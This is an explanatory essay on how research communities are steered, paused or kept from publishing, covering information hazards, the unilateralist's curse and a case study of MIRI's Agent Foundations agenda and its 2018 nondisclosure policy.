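# How organisations steer, redirect and pause research on safety-relevant technical problems

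## How a research community's direction is set, and why it is hard to change

A research community is a group of people who work on related problems, read one another's papers and judge one another's results. Usually nobody runs it. Its direction, meaning the problems most members work on at a given time, results from many separate choices by students, professors, editors, employers and funders. Organisations still try to steer it. Some publish a research agenda, a statement of which problems they think people should work on and why. Some pose open problems, questions precise enough for outsiders to take up without joining the organisation.

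Occasionally, a new finding or argument suggests that a line of research could do harm, and the people who called for the work, or their peers, want to redirect it, keep its results unpublished or stop it. Biologists, cryptographers and AI researchers have all faced such requests. The best-known case is the moratorium (a pause that a whole community agrees, or is required, to observe) on recombinant DNA research, which American microbiologists adopted in 1974. Any such request has to overcome the forces that drew people to the problem.

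### How scientists come to work on a problem

A published agenda has the most influence while a field is young. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with setting the field's early technical agenda. They argue that such lists have lasting effects because a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which trends they take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts, and that these effects grow stronger once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt the same boundaries. They object that AI safety researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal, although it too aims to reduce harm from AI.

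Reputation also pushes scientists to publish, and to publish first, so a scientist who drops a promising problem because it looks dangerous has nothing to show for it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton counted the open sharing of findings among the basic norms of science. Lewis, Millett and colleagues observed in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that, in the life sciences, universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist chose not to publish, and funders increasingly require grantees to make their data public.

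Training then ties people to the field they started in. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large public university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5% came from people applying outside the field of their last degree. Holding grades, background and programme constant, the average change of field was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points against a base rate of 15%. Those who changed field and enrolled took longer to graduate and had no advantage in publications or citations. A recommender in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though that estimate was not statistically significant on the study's main measure. The admissions penalty is small, roughly equivalent to a 0.06-point drop in grade average,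 but applicants have not yet built the reputation and network that established researchers could lose by changing field.

Whether moving benefits a scientist later is less clear. In *Become a better you* (2021), a study of the publication records of more than 14,000 scientists, those who made larger changes of direction were more likely to see their citations rise, and the rise was larger. Xiang and colleagues cite other work that found lower publication success and fewer citations among researchers who changed field. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because *Become a better you* examines scientists who changed direction and succeeded in the new field, and publication records contain little information about people who tried and gave up.

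Which research is easy to start also depends on the available data and tools. In AI, public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, let newcomers compare their results with everyone else's immediately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how mainstream AI came to define progress by these benchmarks. AI tools may now be drawing researchers further towards established topics. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which funds research on foundational questions, describes a January 2026 study in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who did not, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

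Grants fund much of this research, but they steer it less than one might expect because scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic, even when offered substantial money to switch.

By the time an organisation has second thoughts about a research problem it promoted, the problem may have students halfway through a thesis, a benchmark, a conference track and several funders, all of which can continue without the organisation's support. The organisation can take its own staff off the problem, but it can only try to influence everyone else.

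### Norms, disclosure and funding

An organisation that wants to change work it does not control can appeal to norms, restrict disclosure, or use money.

A norm is a shared expectation that researchers enforce through reputation rather than law or contract. Anyone with standing in the field can propose one without funding or authority over anybody, and it can apply across countries and employers. It binds only people who need the good opinion of their peers. A secret military programme does not need it, and a company that earns its money from customers may not need it much. Enforcement also depends on colleagues noticing breaches, which they usually do late. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a biologist's argument for earlier review of experiments, Esvelt (2018) points out that most scientists rationally hide their plans in case a rival publishes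 first. The safety debate therefore tends to begin after the result is out. Colleagues may also not be looking. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Ten papers assessed by a single coder are weak evidence, but they suggest that few people would check whether researchers in this field were following a norm.

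Navaie treats the adoption of a stricter norm as a coordination problem: each laboratory might accept it if the others did, but loses ground by adopting it alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies a similar situation in an economic model of competing AI laboratories. At the start, every laboratory devotes half its capacity to research and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. One laboratory then cuts its research share almost to nothing. Even though its rivals respond by reducing theirs from 50% to 35%, the risk falls only to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would result if a common rule imposed the same cut on every laboratory. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

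The author, the author's employer and later the journal decide whether to disclose a result, and governments can restrict disclosure through classification or export controls. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Controls on disclosure apply only to results, so the research itself can continue in private. A breach is obvious when someone publishes but almost impossible to see when the idea spreads through conversation, and in both cases it is discovered too late to undo. There are many options between full publication and silence. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research, with a procedure for deciding hazardous cases. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who gets access to a result, or not drawing attention to the misuse that a reader might infer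 from it.

Funding is the bluntest way to steer research and the only one that works on people who reject the reasons for steering it. Agencies, foundations and companies can decline proposals, attach conditions or stop paying. This affects only people who depend on their money, not rich firms or anyone with another funder. Funders also have the best view of what research is under way, because applicants describe their work before they do it and report on it afterwards. But funders struggle to specify in advance which work their restrictions should cover. Lewis and colleagues examined the American policy on dual-use research (research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm), which covered only seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms. They thought it was easy to imagine hazardous work that the policy would not cover.

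In practice the levers support one another. To get every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, Esvelt proposed that journals refuse papers that used unscreened DNA, that universities and funders boycott suppliers who would not screen, and that governments subsidise those who did. A norm alone would have relied on the suppliers' goodwill.

### Which knowledge is dangerous?

All three levers assume that somebody can tell harmful research from useful research. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which also does harm.

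Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard that need different precautions. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. In an idea hazard, a general approach or a demonstration that something is possible may be enough for a capable developer, even without specifics. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has a very large number of options and benefits from being shown which ones are promising. Leaving technical details out of a paper addresses data hazards but does little about the other two.

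Bostrom allows that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because information usually does more good than harm and ignorance has its own dangers. Where some response is needed, a society can invest less in finding certain things out, as an alternative to secrecy. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who gain status and power from access to secrets.

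Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and bring useful ones forward, above all those that protect people against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for instance, he wanted to speed up vaccines and diagnostics and delay biological weapons. The approach appeals to funders and institutes because they can move people and money from one problem to another without forbidding anything.

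The main objection is that it is hard to tell in advance which results will protect. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. Bostrom later gave certain forms of geoengineering as an example of what not to develop, while others count geoengineering among the remedies for climate change. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who denies it to the other side. The 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and wonders how far such labels reflect whatever people are worried about at the time. He has also noticed that when he raises an ambiguous case, well-informed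 people often deny that it is ambiguous, some because they think the technology is obviously defensive and others because they think it is obviously offensive.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, defend the approach by pointing to low-emission energy, where governments deliberately brought forward technologies that reduce a known harm. They argue that the strategy requires anticipating what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives relative to others, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable". That modest conclusion seems about right. Classification is easiest for mature technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, and hardest for open problems, because nobody has the results yet. Nielsen advises having independent people from varied backgrounds reassess the classification regularly, so an organisation should expect to reclassify some of the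 problems it has posed.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups could each publish a hazardous result, and each has to judge for itself whether publishing is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the step will then happen too often, even if every group is well-meaning and no group leans towards optimism. In their model a step has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the step does harm. Each group sees that value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the sum looks positive. Write *p* for the chance that one group mistakes a harmful step for a good one. With *N* groups and independent errors, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

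1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty groups it is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%. The risk rises even if no group becomes more reckless, because the outcome depends on whichever group most underestimates the danger, and the largest underestimate tends to grow with the number of groups.

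Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite error, in which good steps are blocked. Suppose that each group also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good step dangerous. If any one of the ten can veto it, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling an initiative and show that it is formally the same problem with the sign changed. Their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council. In the figures for ten groups, a majority vote avoids most errors of both kinds. The middle column drops the assumption that the groups err independently.

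| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful step goes ahead, correlated errors (0.5) | Good step fails to go ahead, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 40% | about 25% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least six of ten must agree | about 3 in a million | about 1% | about 6 in 100,000 |
| Any one group may veto | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 3 in 10,000 | 40% |

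Real groups do not err independently, because their members went to the same universities and read the same papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the prospect of handing AI safety research to AI systems, names shared assumptions, methods and conceptual frameworks as one source of correlated uncertainty among research papers, and the same holds for the people who write them. A simple model is to treat each group's error as the sum of a part shared by all groups and a part of its own. If the error is entirely shared, ten groups are equivalent to one and the 40% falls back to 5%. If the two parts have equal weight, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between groups, the figure is about 25%.

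Correlated errors soften the curse, but they also remove much of the protection that agreement seems to offer, which matters more for anyone who plans to rely on a committee. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers, each of them right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all fourteen are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens in about 1.5% of cases. When ten laboratories with a common training agree that something is safe, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

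Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their data and reasoning, although where the information is itself the hazard, sharing it may be the act in dispute. A group can also decide alone but set a higher threshold for acting, by asking what the step would be worth if every other group had judged it harmful. Under one convenient set of assumptions (true values and errors both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1), the best threshold is 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four, rather than zero. Or groups can keep their own opinions but let an existing institution or a vote decide what they do. If only those able to take the step can vote, the electorate excludes everyone who judged the work unwise early on and never built the ability to do it.

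*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common habit of treating the curse as an inherent flaw in collective action, because agents who know they are fallible can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. The case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, supports that suspicion, since he would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out right better than those who did damage, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They concede, however, that their principle would make matters worse in a community that already defers too much.

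The arithmetic does not support either side in a dispute about stopping research, because an organisation that calls for a halt is also one fallible judge among several. If its call is enough to stop the work, it holds a veto, and the 40% in the bottom row of the table applies to it.

### Why opening and closing a problem are unequal acts

Published knowledge cannot be recalled, whereas a withheld result can still be published later. This is the reason to favour caution, where there is one. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell no one. Other physicists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues. According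 to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, but he could not take back the idea he had shared.

A decision to withhold a result, by contrast, can be reversed at any time. This is an advantage, but also a weakness, because a group must choose to withhold every time it reconsiders, while it only has to choose to publish once. If the ten groups in the example reconsider each year, with new and independent errors, the chance that at least one has released the result within five years is 1 − 0.95^50, about 92%. Groups can realistically withhold a result for a while, but withholding it indefinitely requires more than repeated good judgement.

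Slowing down can still be worthwhile. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to expand a risky technology, separates two benefits of going slowly. People learn how dangerous the technology is, and they gain time to build protection. The model allows for protection being harder to build once the technology operates at large scale. A pause brings neither benefit if nobody uses it to study the risk or work on safeguards.

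Waiting also has drawbacks, and some of them affect safety. Useful results arrive late or not at all, and groups that cannot see each other's findings repeat the same work and the same mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and, with the journal's consent, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no antitoxin was yet available. Lewis and colleagues recount that this apparently responsible decision also limited the number of laboratories able to work on a treatment. Secrecy also left errors unchallenged until others examined the organism, when their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. A long pause is also not fully reversible for the researchers involved, who have to find other problems and, on the evidence about changes of field, lose something with each move.

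Asking researchers to stop work can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that efforts to conceal an idea can backfire, because an enemy who learns of them has reason to think the idea worth pursuing. Governments have sent such signals unintentionally. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. Attempts to suppress a result at a late stage are the worst in this respect, since a public dispute over whether to publish a paper draws attention to the paper. An organisation that wants work to stop has to explain its reasons well enough to persuade honest researchers, but every detail it adds is also available to everyone else.

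This is a reason to act early, before there is a result to dispute. Esvelt recommends that scientists in certain fields submit their plans for review before starting experiments, confidentially if the plan itself would be hazardous. He reports taking a similar approach to gene drives, a method of spreading engineered changes through wild populations. He and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields before publishing a description of the method. The drawback of acting early is that the evidence of danger is weakest then, so the organisation is asking people to give up more on the basis of weaker evidence.

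### Five questions to ask of any attempt

Attempts to steer research are hard to compare because they differ so much in subject and scale. Asking the same five questions about each one makes the comparison easier.

When an organisation asks others to abandon a research problem that it opened and still favours, it gives something up, so its request carries a different weight from one made by a rival or a government.

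The assessment of the risk may have changed because of an experiment, a new argument about old facts, or only because different people were paying attention.

It matters what the organisation asked of others and which lever it used. Asking them to withhold one paper is a much smaller request than asking them to leave a field. If the organisation asked for a pause, it also matters whether anyone named a resumption condition, which is the finding, safeguard or date that would end the pause.

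Who complied is often the hardest thing to establish, because a laboratory that has stopped the research looks the same from outside as one that has only stopped publishing.

Did the pause end with rules for resuming the work, a quiet return to it, a lasting halt, or someone else publishing the result anyway?

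## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: problems opened, then results withheld

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as AI alignment. In 2014 it published a list of mathematical problems and invited outsiders to work on them. In 2018 it began keeping most of its results secret, partly because it feared they might help others build dangerous AI. Its leaders lost faith in the main secret programme in 2020, and in 2024 the institute parted with the team that worked on the original problems.

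The institute had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment.

### Two problems from the 2014 agenda

MIRI published the agenda on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute later changed the title to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning. People now usually call it Agent Foundations.

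*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the premise that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its testers, because the system may find strategies they never imagined. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wanted a theory that defines exactly what problem such a system is meant to solve. They compared their field to computer chess before 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon later described an ideal player that searches every possible line of play. No computer could run that search in full, but Shannon's description gave programmers the concepts they needed to write practical programs.

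Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would be risky to leave to future AI systems. They also wanted solutions that would specifically help make AI safe, rather than more capable in general. This approach applied differential technological development to mathematics, and it depended on being able to tell the two kinds of result apart in advance.

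One of the problems concerns trust. Suppose an AI system designs a smarter replacement for itself. It cannot check what the replacement would do in every situation, because if it could, the replacement would not be smarter. It has to trust its successor on general grounds, for instance that the successor reasons soundly. In formal logic, even this turns out to be hard. If both systems reason from the same axioms *T*, the first would have to prove, for every statement *φ*, that

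if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.

Löb's theorem shows that a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1. A system can prove that a successor's proofs are sound if the successor starts from weaker axioms, but then the axioms weaken with each generation. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. They conceded that it might look like an artefact of formal logic, since a practical system would reason with probabilities, but pointed out that many of the same difficulties reappear in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

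Another problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about the world and assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Someone asked for the 10^100th digit of π would sensibly give each digit a probability of about one in ten. But the correct digit follows logically from the definition of π, so the standard theory requires giving it probability 1 and the others 0. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a ball dropped into a complex machine with two exits. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works but not have time to work out which exit the ball will come out of. Almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, and an AI system would face it when predicting the effects of a plan or a piece of software.

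The institute's best-known result addresses this problem. On 12 September 2016 MIRI (2016) released *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI said at the time that the algorithm learns to give reasonable probabilities to claims faster than deduction can settle them.

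### How outsiders joined

MIRI started recruiting before its agenda was ready. In May 2014 it offered to fund workshops, called MIRIx, that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would organise themselves (MIRI, 2014). A workshop could be several days of research on one problem or a few friends reading papers together. MIRI wanted more people to think about AI safety, and hoped to find researchers to invite to its own workshops and to hire. Its page for the programme lists fifteen groups, including ones in Canberra, Kagoshima, Tel Aviv and Zagreb.

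Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* gave students a reading list to prepare with, from set theory and probability to the latest papers on each topic. It also described two ways of joining the institute. Students could attend a workshop and get to know the staff, or they could solve an open problem from the institute's online forum and post the answer. The forum route required nobody's permission, and it let the institute judge people by their work on its own problems.

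Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $150,000 for the institute to pay three- to six-month stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to retrain for AI safety. The stipends lowered the cost of changing fields, which people otherwise bear themselves.

Publication also allowed outsiders to check the work. Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* collected experts' comments on the institute's papers. One reviewer explained the trust problem through a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is acceptable. In a written reply, which Open Philanthropy published, the institute described a follow-on project to put one of its ideas into a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. Ramana Kumar led the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit. Progress was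 slow, but the institute expected the project to expose any serious problems in the idea.

### The decision to withhold results

In 2017 the institute started a second line of research alongside the agenda. It wanted new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and align from the start. Optimisation is a system's search for better solutions, and the new foundations would replace gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment method that trains neural networks. The work involved writing software to test theoretical ideas, so the institute could now employ good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had needed before.

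In a post on 22 November 2018, Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, described the new programme in general terms and announced that most research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares wrote the post with colleagues and took responsibility for its contents.

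The policy follows from what Soares saw as the aim of the research, which he called "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. He believed that researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and that naming the problem precisely was a large part of solving it. At that stage there are few open problems to give outsiders, because nobody can yet state the questions precisely.

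Soares gave five reasons for the policy. The institute was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. Its half-formed ideas would be of little use to other people. Its researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write everything up or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. They also thought more freely when they did not have to worry that an insight might help someone build more capable AI, which Soares considered a reasonable concern. Even when such a fear turned out to be silly, it was better to have to examine it before making an idea public than before sharing the idea with a colleague.

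The case for withholding results is mostly about speed. To explain why others could wait for them, Soares compared Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, with James Clerk Maxwell, who later expressed them in a few equations. Practical scientists did not need to read Faraday's notebooks, and Soares thought the institute's current research resembled the notebooks at best. He also thought that many scientists had done their best early work in isolation, and that start-up founders found secrecy useful for the same reason.

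Only the worry about helping to build more capable AI treats publication itself as a danger. Soares discussed it with two analogies.

In the favourable case, a theory of alignment would resemble interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1 is given as between 1.378 and 1.450. The bounds show how large the error could be, but the method does not make computers faster. Soares wrote that if alignment research produced results of this kind, the institute should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

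In the less favourable case, the theory would resemble probability theory. The people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability theory, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. But knowing it does not enable anyone to write a program that recognises cats, and a programmer can write one without thinking much about probability. An equally basic theory of alignment might lead to new ways of making AI more capable, perhaps five or ten years after it was published. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which insights would have this effect, so he concluded that the institute should delay releasing its results, possibly for a very long time.

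This is a large retreat from the 2014 agenda, which had relied on choosing problems that were specifically useful for safety. In Bostrom's terms, the institute now feared an idea hazard, which it could not avoid by leaving out technical details. But Soares's analogies describe what might happen without showing how likely it is. He acknowledged that if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, the institute's theories would have little time to influence capabilities. He was unwilling to rely on that because his colleagues disagreed about how much time remained.

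The institute had already applied the same caution to single results. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a member of the institute's board, who recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. It had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. Salamon thought this looked odd, since logical induction contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Soares wrote in the same post that machine learning researchers were not using it. The institute had therefore spent time and worry on a paper that, two years later, had shown no sign of speeding up AI, though Soares considered two years a short time.

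The 2018 policy reversed that procedure. The institute had released results unless somebody objected, and it now withheld them unless somebody made the case for release. Withholding by default spares a group from repeatedly deciding whether to keep a secret, but it also makes it easier to withhold harmless work. At some of the institute's closed retreats, participants understood that they could share ideas outside the group only after a tedious procedure and with everyone's active support. This rule gives each participant a veto, so one person's mistaken fear is enough to block a harmless idea.

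### What the institute expected to gain and lose

Soares's most unusual claim was that publication inhibited researchers' thinking. People who knew that their ideas might have dangerous applications, he wrote, tended to avoid having them until they had thought through the dangers, which they rarely had time to do. He thought this kept researchers from exploring many of the most promising ideas. When the institute set up closed retreats and closed rooms, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions.

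These reports came from the institute's own staff, including Soares, who did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings. But David Manheim recognised the experience. In the discussion under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, he described a similar problem in biosecurity, where specialists avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case it gives somebody the idea. He wrote that keeping what one thinks separate from what one may say has a real downside.

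Soares also listed the drawbacks of secrecy, which he expected to be substantial. The institute would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and to raise money from donors who could not see its work. It would get fewer ideas and corrections from visitors and from scientists elsewhere, and outside researchers would not benefit from its insights as they arose. Secrecy would also create logistical work and social difficulties. The institute would try to make up for the damage to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, but he expected the institute to suffer the other drawbacks in full. He added that publishing later would give others less time to build on a result, and that somebody might waste effort rediscovering it in the meantime.

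These drawbacks had kept the institute from adopting the policy years earlier. The policy would hardly have been workable for a young organisation that still needed to win over donors and recruits. By 2018 the institute had more money and no longer regarded outreach as its particular strength.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the institute as the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step would at least give the community data about its consequences. OpenAI soon tried a milder form of withholding, a staged release.

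Researchers who followed the institute's work had mixed views of the policy, often within a single comment. Ben Pace called it a very bad strategy for building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation concerned only with research. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on agents with limited goals, supported the reasoning but said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights the institute already had. Donald Hobson thought Soares had overlooked trainees. He argued that the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were probably still students, and that those who learned from the institute's papers now would have years of relevant thinking behind them when they began research. He suggested that the institute post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

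### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 the institute still saw steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that its unpublished research programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the staff had carried out the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Pace was part of the problem, because he thought the field had a deadline and that a project too slow to meet it was not worth continuing.

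Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue parts of the programme and others started new experiments. The leaders remained pessimistic about approaches popular elsewhere, so they had no obvious replacement for the programme.

The institute's finances in 2020 allow a rough check on one of the drawbacks Soares had predicted. By the time of the update, it had received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and roughly $1.1 million from other donors. It spent a little over $7.4 million, more than planned because of the pandemic, and held no formal fundraiser that winter. Two years of secrecy had evidently not cut off its income. But more than four fifths of the money came from two institutional funders, which could more easily ask questions in private than ordinary donors could, so it is hard to judge from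 these figures how secrecy affected other donors.

The policy's damage to recruitment is harder to separate from other causes. Before the policy, solving a published problem was a recognised way to get a job at the institute. In March 2019 an update to Soares's guide advised programmers to apply for a workshop and then for an engineering position, with no need to know the institute's research. By June 2022 the institute was hiring less and had stopped running those workshops. It referred newcomers to advice on independent research and to a contact at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The pandemic and the failure of the programme probably account for much of this decline.

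The institute still kept some contact with outsiders. It continued to pay the basic expenses of MIRIx groups after the policy took effect, and it wrote a field guide for them. Some staff and associates went on publishing. In its 2020 update, the institute singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. It also praised infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when none of the hypotheses being considered is true. However, the institute warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

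### Did secrecy help?

The critics' strongest evidence comes from Abram Demski, who worked on the institute's public agenda and also had experience of its secret research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that his impression was that this slowed it down significantly. He acknowledged that some at the institute disagreed, and he still thought that some work, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, should stay secret. But highly secretive research had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never been clear how it was supposed to improve the world. The staff had an idea that something would happen if they found something good enough, "although what exactly was unclear, at least to me."

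Demski's testimony conflicts with the earlier reports that closed rooms helped people think, but both could be right. A retreat of a few days may free people to speculate, while years without outside criticism may leave them attached to ideas that an outsider would have quickly questioned. The institute could have continued the retreats without a secrecy rule that covered most of its research for years.

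A comment from 2018 is a small example of what outside readers can offer. Soon after Soares's post appeared, John Maxwell pointed out that the institute used "optimization" to mean both finding the maximum or minimum of a function and acting on the world to satisfy preferences. He thought these had little in common and that treating them as one was causing confusion. The withheld programme was a search for new foundations of optimisation. Maxwell may have been wrong, or the staff may have already dealt with the point, but he could raise it only because Soares had described the programme publicly. He also argued for using several independent teams, as NASA has done when it had separate groups write the same software, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

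Soares had already answered some of these complaints. Most people looked at him oddly when he said he was excited about logical induction, and readers of the institute's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. He concluded that they were not gaining much from his explanations, and he expected to communicate better once the ideas were more mature. This is a fair reply to the complaint that outsiders lost useful knowledge. It is a less convincing reply to the complaint that outsiders could not check the work, because a reader who misunderstands a proof's purpose can still find a mistake in it, and the reviewers for Open Philanthropy had discussed the institute's technical work in detail.

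When the programme ended, outsiders had almost nothing to learn from, because the 2020 update described the approach only in broad terms. Another group could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was correct, or avoid the same path if the theory was at fault. The data Clark had hoped for are thin for the same reason. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the withheld results were ever dangerous. A failed attempt to align AI might still contain ideas that would make AI systems more capable, so the failure alone does not show that the caution was unnecessary.

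It does not show that secrecy caused the failure either. The institute's public research, which had the same leadership and overlapping aims, offers a rough comparison. The leaders eventually lost hope in that research too, because they did not expect it to yield enough in the time available. Since it was public, though, other people could use its papers and continue the work without the leaders.

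### After the institute left its own agenda

By 2023 the institute had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, and in January 2024 it published a strategy that put policy and public communication first. Harlan Stewart, who took over its newsletter, explained that its leaders had grown more pessimistic about alignment research and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development. The institute hired communications staff and set up a team to work on technical questions in AI governance.

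The Agent Foundations team did not fit this plan. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had grown increasingly doubtful that such work could produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group within the institute's legal and financial structure, with its own restricted funds. It decided against both but praised the team's work. The institute also ended the MIRIx programme in 2024.

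The institute's reason this time was that it no longer expected answers to the public problems to arrive in time. Nobody cited danger, and the institute did not ask anyone else to stop. Demski recalled that several people inside and outside the institute had advised him to continue with roughly the same research.

Demski had to find his own funding. Much of his research time in the first half of 2024 had gone into discussions of the team's future, and then into job and grant applications. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month, had no grant yet, and had set up a page where readers could support him with monthly payments. He planned to keep working on the trust problem. He wanted to know under what conditions an AI system would preserve safety-relevant properties in its successors, and under what conditions people could justifiably trust an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein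 had posed much the same question ten years earlier.

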